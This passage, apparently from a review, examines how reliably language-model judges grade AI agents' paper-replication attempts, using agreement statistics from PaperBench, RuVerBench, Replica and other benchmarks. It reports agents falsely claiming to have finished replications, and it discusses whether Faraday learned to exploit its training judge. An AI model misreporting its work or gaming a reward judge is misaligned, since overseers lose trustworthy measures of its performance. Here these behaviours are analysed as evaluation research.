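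The same gap affects the main caveat in PaperBench's limitations section, that the judge is less accurate than an expert. This is probably true, but the experiment could not have shown otherwise, because it counted every disagreement with the expert as the judge's mistake.

Studies of other kinds of work suggest how much the missing number matters. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for professional reasoning, two experts and several judges checked the same rubric criteria in answers to 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other with a macro F1 of 0.813 and a kappa of 0.589. A judge built on o4-mini averaged 0.801 and 0.603 against the two experts, so its agreement with them was slightly lower than their agreement with each other by macro F1 and slightly higher by kappa. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which concerns financial research reports, three experts and a panel of three models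 graded 4,052 sampled items. Agreement averaged 84.8% between models and people and 81.1% between one person and another. In either setting, a judge that matched one expert 83% of the time would be about as good as a second expert.

It is unclear whether experts disagree that much about replication attempts. Checking whether a log records a training run takes little interpretation, but deciding whether an unfamiliar implementation is faithful to a loosely worded method takes a good deal. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark of research plans written by language models, two annotators answered the same yes-or-no rubric questions and agreed on 88.4% of them. If the two were equally reliable and erred independently, each was wrong about 6% of the time. If JudgeEval's human labels had that error rate, a judge that is right 88% of the time would appear to be right 83% of the time.

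Errors that the judge and the expert share, by contrast, make the judge look better than it is. If a README wrongly describes an experiment as complete and both believe it, the judge's verdict counts as correct. Without a second grader, the measured accuracy could therefore be too low or too high.

The claim is easier to accept for Result Match leaves than for Code Development leaves. An F1 score of 0.94 on Result Match leaves little room for a second expert to do better, but 0.72 on Code Development is low enough that a competent second reader might well beat it, and nobody has measured whether one would. Starace and colleagues are more cautious in their appendix than in their introduction, describing JudgeEval as an early step and saying that more work is needed to improve judges' accuracy and understand their weaknesses. They also note that the judge can grade the same submission differently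 from run to run because its model's answers vary.

### Prepared attempts and agents' attempts

The researchers' description of JudgeEval mentions no attempts by agents. This could bias the result in either direction.

Code adapted from the original authors' repository tends to use the paper's own names and structure, which makes it easier to match to the requirements. The repositories for almost all the papers are online, so a judge model could have seen some of the code during training. Starace and colleagues raise the same concern about the agents, but consider it unlikely to affect models of early 2025 because the papers were so recent. Agents also give misleading accounts of their submissions. The researchers found in the logs of their main experiment that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, in many cases because it claimed to have finished the whole replication.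 A researcher preparing a test case has no particular reason to put such a claim in the README.

On the other hand, a real research codebase may be much larger than what an agent produces in a few hours, so cutting files could reduce SimpleJudge's accuracy more on JudgeEval. Short submissions that plainly lack most of the required work should be easier to grade.

Researchers can test a judge on both constructed examples and real attempts. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, does this for its agentic judge. For each of 109 criteria, its developers took a correct solution and made two versions, one that clearly satisfied the criterion and one with a deliberate violation that was unambiguous but not trivial to find. The judge graded each of the 218 examples three times, and 98.2% of its 654 verdicts were correct. It missed the violation in 11 of the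 327 verdicts on flawed examples and wrongly objected in one of the 327 verdicts on clean ones. The developers then validate the judge separately on agents' actual attempts to see how it performs on the material it will grade.

High scores on constructed examples are expected, since each has a single clear answer. JudgeEval is harder because its graders had to judge whole attempts, with whatever ambiguities they contained. But it has no counterpart to the other half of the *MBABench-2.0* procedure, which is the half closest to how PaperBench uses its judge.

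### No published rerun

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of JudgeEval with a newer model or a different design of judge, although PaperBench's code is public in OpenAI's *Frontier Evals* repository. Starace and colleagues expected better judges to make the benchmark's scores more reliable over time. The Inspect Evals version of PaperBench, updated in December 2025, still gives o3-mini as the judge in its scoring instructions and lists no JudgeEval results. Its judge also accepts only OpenAI models because it relies on OpenAI's token-counting software, so comparing judges from different developers would require changing the code.

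Newer results under the name "JudgeEval" come from a different dataset. *Idea2Plan* reused the name for its own test of judges, built from 30 papers with one generated research plan for each. This test fixes two weaknesses of the original because language models wrote the material and two annotators graded all of it, with a third settling disagreements. GPT-5 was the best judge, with an F1 score of 0.937. Comparing that score with o3-mini's 0.83 on the original doesn't measure progress, because checking whether a research plan mentions a suitable baseline is far easier than checking whether a repository implements one correctly.

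Any current model would probably beat o3-mini on the original test, given how much better models have become at reading and writing code, but agreement with human graders does not always rise with general ability. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests agents on replicating studies in the social and behavioural sciences, compared two judge models with human grades on 128 checkpoints covering the design, execution and interpretation of a replication. GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.659 with the human grades, while those of the newer GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.525. Greater strictness alone doesn't explain this difference, because subtracting the same amount from every grade leaves a correlation unchanged. The developers kept GPT-4o as their main judge.

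Changing what the judge is given may matter as much as changing the model. A rerun could give SimpleJudge a correct implementation along with the paper, which might help most on Code Development leaves. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested a similar change on judges of agents that convert neuroscience datasets into a usable form. When the judges had only the dataset's paper, its published code and the task description, their ratings correlated at about 0.25 with a human evaluator's. The correlation rose to about 0.50 when they had an expert's own solution to compare against, still below the 0.607 between two human evaluators. Even then, the judge agreed more closely with another judge, at 0.726, than with the human, so it was still not applying the human's standards.

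The original authors' code would be the obvious reference for a paper-replication judge, but someone would first have to fill its gaps and fix its bugs for every paper.

Researchers have mostly tested newer judges on other kinds of agent work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduced RuVerBench, which covers coding and long research tasks. Its developers call it the first benchmark of rubric checking for agents' work. Starace and colleagues had also tested judges item by item more than a year earlier, using attempts they had prepared themselves.

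## Newer judge models on long agent work, and how far human graders agree

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (June 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test set with two advantages over JudgeEval. AI systems produced all the work in it, and two groups of people independently labelled every item. It contains no attempts to replicate papers, so it is only a comparison here, but it measures how well newer judges check single requirements in long agent work.

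### What RuVerBench contains

Each of the 2,458 items pairs a piece of work with one requirement that the work either meets or fails. In 1,615 items, the work is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens. The other 843 use transcripts of coding agents working on 210 tasks in software repositories. These transcripts average 49,400 tokens, can run to 180 turns, and include failed attempts and repairs. The judge reads the whole transcript but has no tools. SimpleJudge also has no tools, but it reads the finished files instead of the transcript.

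The developers took the requirements from four existing benchmarks. A hired team and an internal group then separately labelled all the items. They agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa = 0.808), and the developers settled each disagreement by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item.

The coding agents met 698 of the 843 requirements, so a judge that passed everything would have an accuracy of 0.83. RuVerBench therefore uses balanced accuracy, calculated separately for four categories of requirement and then averaged. For coding, the categories are Task (the requested behaviour and code changes), Planning (how the agent tracked its progress), Tools (the correct use of tools and their outputs) and Rules (safety, project and communication rules).

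### Scores of 18 judges

The table gives balanced accuracy multiplied by 100. The developers accessed the closed models in April and May 2026, so later releases are missing.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding | Task | Tools | Planning | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 92.6 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | 84.7 | 90.3 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
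| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 89.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2 | 81.3 | 86.7 | 74.4 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 91.5 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 90.6 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 76.4 |
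| Seed 2.0 Pro | 91.3 | 78.7 | 75.3 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 73.9 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 88.8 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 76.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 89.3 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 64.7 | 83.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 80.1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 66.8 |
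| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 61.4 | 75.6 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 | 56.8 | 72.0 | 62.8 | 55.2 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 | | | | |

The 17 judges other than Llama span about nine points on research reports and 19 points on coding. A test on reports is therefore a poor way to choose a judge for code. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, is less than two points behind GPT-5.4 on reports but 15 points behind on coding.

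GPT-5.4 comes close to the human average on coding, but the two groups of human graders differed widely. The hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2, with GPT-5.4 in between. The comparison also favours the humans, because where the two groups agreed, their shared verdict became the correct answer. A mistake that both groups made is therefore marked correct for them and counts against any judge that avoided it.

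The 1.1-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the human average is also too small to mean much, because only 145 coding requirements were unmet. Planning and Tools have about 90 items each. If the unmet requirements are spread evenly over the categories, each of these two has about 15, and wrongly passing one more of them would lower a judge's overall coding score by 0.8 points.

For paper replication, the Task column is probably the most relevant, since checking whether an agent made a requested change is closest to grading a Code Development leaf. No judge scored above 87.1 on Task, and stronger models did only slightly better than weaker ones. GPT-OSS-120B trailed GPT-5.4 by 12 points on coding overall but by only 1.5 on Task. Stronger models also improved least on Code Development in JudgeEval. The newer judges gained more on Tools and Rules, where a judge must track many small events across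 a long transcript.

### Two kinds of mistake

RuVerBench examines wrong verdicts by the leading models and finds two main patterns, which it calls partial satisfaction and requirement expansion. In partial satisfaction, a judge accepts incomplete evidence. For example, one coding requirement asked the agent to combine similar tests into a single test with parameters. GPT-5.4 saw some tests of this kind and passed the requirement, although other tests still repeated each other. In requirement expansion, a judge adds a condition of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a filter for code matching public repositories, because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary measure.

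A judge could easily make both mistakes when grading replications. It might pass an Execution leaf that calls for five datasets after finding results for only four, or fail a correct loss function because the code arranges the terms differently from the paper.

The leading judges also differed in strictness, and how they differed depended on the material. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions, or conditions that had never arisen, as requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 more often overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted near matches, while Claude Opus was strict about facts and formatting. A judge's strictness on other material is therefore weak evidence of how strict it will be on replication attempts.

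Some of the disagreement may come from different instructions. The annotators had a guide with nine decision rules, including that a plan to do something does not show that the agent did it, and that a pass requires positive evidence, not just the absence of a visible violation. The judges' prompt for coding items was shorter and contained neither of these rules.

Telling judges to be strict, as SimpleJudge's prompt does, had inconsistent effects. On a fifth of the coding items, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These changes are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because the subset has only about 30 unmet requirements and a single verdict in a small category could move the overall score by about four points. Still, they give no reason to assume that a strict prompt makes a judge more accurate.

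### What carries over to paper replication

In RuVerBench, as in replication grading, the judge checks one requirement at a time against a large amount of evidence, much of it irrelevant, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. Grading several requirements in one call sharply lowered most coding scores, which supports SimpleJudge's practice of grading each leaf separately.

The content is less similar to that of paper replication. Many coding requirements concern an agent's conduct, such as whether it read a file before editing it or replied in the right language. The judge does not have to understand a research paper, decide whether an implementation is faithful to a vague description, or compare new results with published ones. Coding agents also meet a far larger share of their requirements than agents did in early replication attempts. Balanced accuracy corrects for that difference only if a judge's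 sensitivity and specificity stay the same on the new material.

The developers also removed the hardest requirements to grade. They dropped about 6% of the source rubrics as ambiguous or unverifiable, including requirements that called for subjective judgement or depended on missing information, and they also excluded requirements that combined several independent conditions. A PaperBench judge must grade every requirement, including leaves that require an experiment to have been run on every model, dataset and training setup. If judges could only have guessed on 6% of items, a judge that scored 89.4 on the rest would have scored about 87 overall. The loss is modest, but the share of unclear requirements in replication rubrics could be higher, and nobody has published an estimate.

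A judge's rank also depends on which agent produced the work. RuVerBench ranked the 18 judges separately on transcripts from each of four coding agents, and the rankings correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.89. A judge that does well on one agent's work will usually do well on another's, but the best judge may differ.

### The limit set by human disagreement

When two experts grade a leaf differently, a judge's grade can't match both. This limit on a judge's agreement with experts is often called the human ceiling.

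*PRBench* (November 2025), the benchmark of professional reasoning on which o4-mini matched a second expert, is a clear example from outside agent work. The kappa between its two experts was 0.589. GPT-4.1 did as well as o4-mini, averaging 0.605 against the experts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.535. The developers chose o4-mini for its lower cost. (A different *PRBench*, from March 2026, asks agents to reproduce computational results from physics papers, and these figures have nothing to do with it.)

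Independent experts who reviewed the rubrics accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, so poor rubrics don't obviously explain the disagreement among the expert graders. People can evidently agree that a criterion is sensible and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

But "ceiling" is a misleading name for the agreement between two experts, because a judge can exceed it. Suppose half of all requirements are met, and each expert independently gets a share e of them wrong. The two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

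agreement between experts = (1 − e)² + e², which gives a kappa of (1 − 2e)²

A judge that never made a mistake would disagree with an expert only where the expert was wrong:

agreement with one expert = 1 − e, which gives a kappa of 1 − 2e

A flawless judge's kappa with one expert can therefore be no higher than the square root of the kappa between experts. For PRBench this limit is √0.589, or about 0.77. On these assumptions, the best judges and the experts each made mistakes on about 11% of criteria. The judges agreed with an expert as well as a second expert did, but their kappa was still well below 0.77.

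The limit also depends on what a judge is compared with. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a judge scored the same 168 generated images. The judge's kappa with each person ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, which was within the range for pairs of people. Its kappa with the four people's majority label was 0.73, higher than for any pair of people. This figure was higher because a majority label contains fewer individual mistakes and is easier to agree with, not because the judge had become more reliable. A study that compares its judge with a consensus, but its experts only with one another, will make the judge look better than the experts.

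Two studies closer to replication report how well human graders agree on whole pieces of agent work. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of agents using phone apps and agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts graded 135 submissions to a science benchmark. The judge's kappa with each expert was between 0.66 and 0.88, and it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

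For individual leaves in paper replication, the corresponding number is still missing. Falck and colleagues measured experts' agreement only on rankings of whole attempts.

### Two levels or three

Human agreement also depends on the grading scale and the wording of the rubric. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, using reports from three commercial research agents. This is another comparison from outside replication. Nine annotators and three judge models graded 303 reports against expert-written criteria, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers then merged "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" to get two levels.

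| Judge | Macro F1, two levels | Macro F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative. It probably does add ambiguity, but the table makes the effect look larger than it is, because random verdicts would score about 0.5 with two equally common levels and only 0.33 with three. As a share of the distance from random to perfect, average agreement fell from about 46% to 32%. Some loss was also inevitable, because graders can disagree between two levels that a pass-or-fail scale would merge. The result favours PaperBench's pass-or-fail leaves over Replica's fractional scores if the aim is agreement with experts. It does not show that two levels measure the quality of the work better,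 since they give an almost complete experiment the same verdict as a missing one.

The wording of the criteria had a similarly large effect. Short examples within the criteria raised two-level agreement by one to three points. When a language model rewrote and expanded the criteria, agreement fell by about 20 points. If the human labels were still based on the original wording, part of that drop came from the judge grading a different requirement. Even so, the drop is a warning for benchmarks such as Replica, in which a language model writes the rubrics.

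Judges scored much higher on RuVerBench than on ResearchRubrics, even though RuVerBench took some of its report items from ResearchRubrics. Better models can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 85.6 on RuVerBench's reports, while the much stronger GPT-5 had a macro F1 of about 0.72 on ResearchRubrics. The measures and many of the items differ, but the comparison suggests that removing unclear requirements and settling disputed labels can greatly raise a judge's measured performance.

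### Why matching a human grader may not be enough

Even if a replication judge agreed with experts as often as they agree with one another, its errors could do more damage than theirs, because an agreement rate measures how often errors occur but not how they are distributed.

A judge might grade a rubric with 400 equally weighted leaves and get 10% of them wrong, with wrong passes and wrong failures equally likely. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the replication score is typically off by 1.6 percentage points. If the leaves instead form ten groups of 40, and the judge has a 10% chance of misreading each group and wrongly passing or failing all of it, the average error rate is the same, but the score is typically off by ten percentage points.

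On the riddle benchmark *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, with kappas around 0.8. Yet individual judges made systematic errors, rejecting 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that were simply correct. A replication judge with the same bias would penalise an agent throughout its submission for implementing a method correctly but unconventionally. *Beyond correlation* (2024) argues that one overall correlation can hide such discrepancies, and analyses items separately by how uncertain their human labels are.

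Human experts have blind spots too. But if several experts share the grading, their individual habits partly average out, whereas a benchmark with one judge applies the same habits to every submission. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows why a longer test does not solve this. When a benchmark compares systems, the error variance in their scores includes these two terms:

(system-by-item variance) / (number of items) + (system-by-judge variance) / (number of judges)

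The first term reflects that some questions happen to suit some systems, and it shrinks as the test gets longer. The second reflects a judge's tendency to favour particular systems, and adding questions does not reduce it when there is only one judge. Anand measured both on chat questions that judges scored from 0 to 5. With six current judge models, the highest reliability a single judge could reach with any number of questions was between 0.80 and 0.93 across the four question sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, this limit rose to 0.99, although they favoured whichever answer came first. Anand did not test pass-or-fail rubrics.

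Adding judges reduces the second term only if their errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this on short language tasks with 100 human labels per item. If the average correlation between judges' errors is φ, k judges count as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Nine models from seven developers counted as 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while Kohli estimated that panels of ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a higher correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although each was 91–93% accurate. Three judges with that correlation count as only 1.4 independent votes.

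These results may overstate how much judges share real mistakes. When a human label is wrong, every judge that grades the item correctly is wrongly marked as mistaken. If 5% of the labels were wrong and three judges with a measured accuracy of 92% made independent mistakes, their recorded errors would still have a correlation of about 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels would matter little. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had the same problem with short texts. Their language-model judges repeated 96% of the most confident errors made by a classifier, a very different kind of model that writes no text. Independent errors would have given about 50%. But on the test sets with several human raters, 62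 of the classifier's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about.

RuVerBench offers better evidence on this question because it settled disputed labels. It compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of 20.6% on coding and 16.1% on reports, which it describes as surprisingly low. If overlap means the number of items both judges missed divided by the number that at least one missed, independent errors would have given about 7% and 4%. So the judges did share errors, but the implied correlation is only about 0.2 to 0.25, less than half of what Hossain and colleagues found for their three frontier judges. A second judge from another developer may therefore add more on agent work than the studies of short answers suggest.

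When a judge is used to compare agents, the more direct check is whether its bias differs between them. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* checks this for eight versions of an image generator. With a correction for how the researchers had chosen the images, the judge scored slightly lower than the average person, by 0.067, and this bias did not differ detectably between versions. The same check on a replication judge would need experts to grade submissions from several agents.

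## Comparing whole attempts: expert rankings and ratings

Experts can also judge replication attempts as a whole, without a rubric. If they rank several attempts, researchers can check whether a judge's scores produce the same order. This tests the rubric as well as the judge's grading, so a judge can fail even if it agrees with experts on nearly every requirement. In JudgeEval, the human graders and the judge used the same rubric. If that rubric had omitted something important, neither would have graded it, and they would have agreed just as often. An expert who ranks whole attempts can consider anything in them. But a judge can order attempts correctly and still give them inaccurate scores.

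### Kendall's tau

Researchers often measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of attempts and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (S) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (O):

τ = (S − O) / (S + O)

Suppose an expert ranks three attempts A, B, C, from best to worst. A judge scores A 0.70, B 0.50 and C 0.55, so its ranking is A, C, B.

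| Pair | Expert prefers | Judge prefers | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | same |
| A and C | A | A | same |
| B and C | B | C | opposite |

Tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings have an average tau of 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, here two thirds. Tau doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so putting C ahead of B by 0.05 lowers tau as much as putting C ahead by 0.50 would.

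Matching an expert's ranking of three attempts once is weak evidence that a judge is reliable, since a random ranking would match one time in six. Six attempts give 15 pairs to compare, and a random ranking would agree with the expert on all of them only one time in 720.

### Replica's ranking study

The most direct test of this kind on machine-learning replication concerns Replica's judge, which Falck and colleagues used to train Faraday. They collected 117 rankings from 20 researchers who had doctorates or were working towards them, and paid £150 per task. The researchers saw the paper, the original figure and everything each agent had produced, including its code, write-up and a transcript of its work, but did not know which agent had made which attempt. They had to explain what the original figure showed, suggest how to reproduce it and justify their ranking. The instructions asked them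 to focus on the science instead of the formatting, and otherwise to trust their own judgement.

The 117 rankings come from two studies. In the first, 19 people produced 76 rankings of attempts at ten tasks. Each ranking covered six attempts at one task: four from different stages of Faraday's training, one by Claude Opus 4.8 and one by GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues compared these rankings with those of the rubric judge and the plain-prompt judge. They had modelled the plain-prompt judge's single prompt on the participants' instructions.

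The last two columns of the table convert the published taus into pairs, ignoring ties.

| Rankings compared | Tau | Pairs in the same order | Out of 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated rankings | 0 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Plain-prompt judge and a person | 0.15 | 58% | 8.6 |
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% | 8.9 |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% | 9.8 |
| Two runs of the plain-prompt judge | 0.46 | 73% | 11.0 |
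| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% | 12.5 |

On these tasks, the rubric judge agreed with a person on only one or two more pairs out of 15 than a random ranking would. It agreed on one more pair than the plain-prompt judge for every three or four rankings.

The appendix gives no confidence intervals for the taus, but they must be wide. About eight people ranked the attempts at each task, and their rankings were all compared with the same ranking from the judge, so the 76 results are far from independent. If the judge had ranked at random, its average tau over ten such tasks would typically have differed from zero by about 0.08. The judge's agreement with people is probably real, but its true average on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from about 0.04 to 0.34.

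### What the choice of tasks does to the figures

Falck and colleagues wanted to know which of the two judges was closer to human opinion, so they chose tasks on which the judges' rankings differed. They started with 131 tasks that they considered manageable for someone with a general machine-learning background, and kept those on which each judge's six scores were more spread out than on the median task. From these, they chose the ten most disputed, with at most one per paper.

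This procedure probably lowers both judges' agreement with people. When the judges order a pair differently, a person can agree with only one of them, so the judges' average agreement gets closer to 50% as the share of such pairs grows. Suppose people side with the judges on 70% of the pairs that the judges order alike, and split evenly on the rest. Each judge's tau with a person is then 0.36 if the judges disagree on a tenth of all pairs and 0.20 if they disagree on half, even though neither judge is any worse in the second case.

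The judge's tau on ordinary Replica tasks could therefore be well above 0.19. But the requirement that scores be widely spread removes tasks on which the attempts were hard to tell apart, which would make tau lower on ordinary tasks than on the selected ones. Falck and colleagues did not collect rankings on a random sample of tasks, so the figure for ordinary tasks is unknown. All ten tasks also came from the machine-learning papers used in training, so the study did not cover the papers on AI for science that they used to test Faraday.

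The selection treated the two judges alike, so it did not bias the comparison between them. When the judges clearly ordered a pair differently, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time (p = 0.109, corresponding to a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 77%). The result favours the rubric judge but is compatible with no difference.

The 63% figure is also hard to reconcile with the taus. If people side with the rubric judge on 63% of disputed pairs, its tau should exceed the other judge's by about half the share of pairs in dispute. The actual gap is 0.04, which would mean the judges disagreed on only about one pair in 13, surprisingly few for tasks chosen because they were disputed. This may be partly because the 63% excludes pairs that either judge scored nearly equally, while the taus include them. In any case, the study doesn't establish that writing a rubric for each task brought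 the judge closer to human opinion.

### Does the judge capture human taste?

Falck and colleagues conclude that their judge "reliably captures human taste", while acknowledging that it disagreed with people on several tasks. The judge is reliable in the sense that two runs usually give similar rankings, but the study offers much weaker evidence that its rankings agree with people's.

The consistency figures are not quite comparable either. The 0.66 compares one judge with itself, whereas the 0.30 compares two different people, who may care about different things. The human equivalent of the 0.66 would come from asking one person to rank the same attempts twice. Two runs of the judge also presumably share one rubric, so any fault in it skews both rankings the same way and increases their agreement. Asking Claude to write several rubrics for each task would show how much the ranking depends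 on the choice of rubric.

Human disagreement explains part of the low tau. If people depart from a shared standard independently, the square-root limit described for kappa also applies to tau, so even a judge that matched the standard perfectly would have an average tau of only √0.30, or about 0.55, with one person. On the same assumption, one person would order about 77% of pairs the way the standard does, and the rubric judge about 67%. The judge's own inconsistency explains little of the low tau, because even if the 0.19 comes from single runs, averaging over many runs would raise it only to about 0.23.

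These estimates suggest that the judge does worse than a typical expert, but the real gap is probably smaller. The tasks were selected because at least one judge was likely to be wrong on them, and there was no similar selection for tasks that people were likely to get wrong. The judge may also have applied a different standard from the experts rather than misapplied the same one. Two of its five dimensions are how well the agent used its computing budget and whether it followed its instructions, and a person who cared mainly about the experiment could have weighed both differently.

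People may agree more easily on narrower questions. Three human raters grading the checkpoints in *ReplicatorBench*, the social-science benchmark, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.591, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha and tau are different measures, but the result fits the common-sense view that two experts can agree on most of the facts about an attempt and still rank it differently.

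### Preferences in cases that the judge selected

The second Replica study tested whether people preferred Faraday's attempts to those of Claude and GPT-5.5. Eleven people gave 41 rankings on 29 tasks, each time ranking one attempt by each agent. Falck and colleagues used only sets of three in which the rubric judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both other agents, a large margin that is as much as a whole dimension of the rubric is worth.

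People ranked Faraday first in 29 of 41 cases (71%). They preferred it to Claude in 80% of cases and to GPT-5.5 in 88%. Random rankings would put Faraday first a third of the time, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the 41 rankings were independent, a 95% interval for the 71% would be about 56% to 82%.

The result shows that when the judge gave Faraday a clear win, people usually agreed. This is like measuring a judge's precision without its recall. Attempts by Claude or GPT-5.5 that people would have preferred but the judge scored lower could not have entered the study. As Falck and colleagues say, the study cannot show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

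The result also doesn't clearly show that the judge's verdicts were informative. If people would rank Faraday first in 71% of all sets of three, regardless of the judge's verdicts, then a judge that assigned its large margins at random would have produced the same result. To settle this, people could also rank a comparison group of sets, either ones in which the judge gave Claude or GPT-5.5 the clear win or ones drawn at random. If Faraday came first much less often in those sets, the judge's margin would reflect something that people also value.

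The gap matters more because Faraday's training rewarded it for high scores from this judge. If the judge has a weakness, such as a bias toward thorough write-ups, training will have encouraged Faraday to exploit it. Claude and GPT-5.5 were not trained on this judge's scores. The same judge produced the headline results, in which Faraday beat both rivals on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. Faraday's advantage could come from better replication, from a better fit to what the judge scores highly, or from both, and the judge's scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

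Exploitation would show up in the 12 cases in which people did not rank Faraday first, but these cases do not prove it. People disagree with one another often enough to explain many of them. Selecting cases with large margins also tends to pick out those in which the judge happened to overrate Faraday, which would lower the 71% even if training had exploited nothing.

The risk is lower because Faraday never saw the rubrics, and its training did not use the science tasks' papers or rubrics. But the judge model and its five dimensions stayed the same throughout, so a general habit that earned high scores from the judge could have carried over. Eleven of the 29 tasks came from the science papers, but Falck and colleagues give no separate figures for them.

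The first study's rankings could provide a more direct check. Every participant ranked attempts from four stages of training, and Faraday had the same time limit and coding tool at the last two. If the judge scored attempts from the last stage higher than those from the stage before, but people did not rank them higher, that would suggest Faraday was learning to raise its scores without producing better replications. If people also preferred the later attempts, the training had probably improved the replications. Falck and colleagues do not report this comparison.

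They also showed Faraday's work to the researchers behind four of the original papers. Their comments were mixed. One called a task design clever, while another thought the problem Faraday had chosen was too easy. Such comments can reveal faults that a rubric misses, but they don't include scores to compare with the judge's. Two further results rely only on the judge. Faraday outscored Claude on five of eight full-scale replications, and it beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 tasks that Claude had invented by altering the data or claims of real papers. Falck and colleagues caution that they never validated the judge on either kind of task.

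### Human ratings in other replication studies

A human study can provide evidence that an agent works well without validating the judge that scores it. In *Paper2Code*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) built PaperCoder, which turns a paper into a code repository, and scored its output with language-model judges. For 21 further papers, they asked the researchers who wrote them to evaluate the generated code. These researchers rated PaperCoder's repository best in 88% of cases, and 92% of them found it helpful.

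The raters are among the people best placed to say whether code implements a paper faithfully, although they may favour code that resembles their own. But both percentages are about PaperCoder and would be the same whatever scores the judges had given. Validating the judges requires comparing their scores with the raters' opinions of the same repositories, one paper at a time. Even if the judges and raters agree that PaperCoder is best overall, the judges may be unable to tell its good repositories from its bad ones.

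*AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2025) also presents a system for reproducing experiments. Its benchmark includes verified implementations and measures how faithfully the generated code reproduces the method and how well it performs when run. The performance check does not depend on a language model's opinion, but it is only partial, since code can reach the right accuracy with the wrong method. Falck and colleagues describe the judges in both projects as calibrated to humans. Calibration alone would be weaker evidence than a test on new attempts, because a judge can be adjusted to fit one set of human ratings and then do worse on another.

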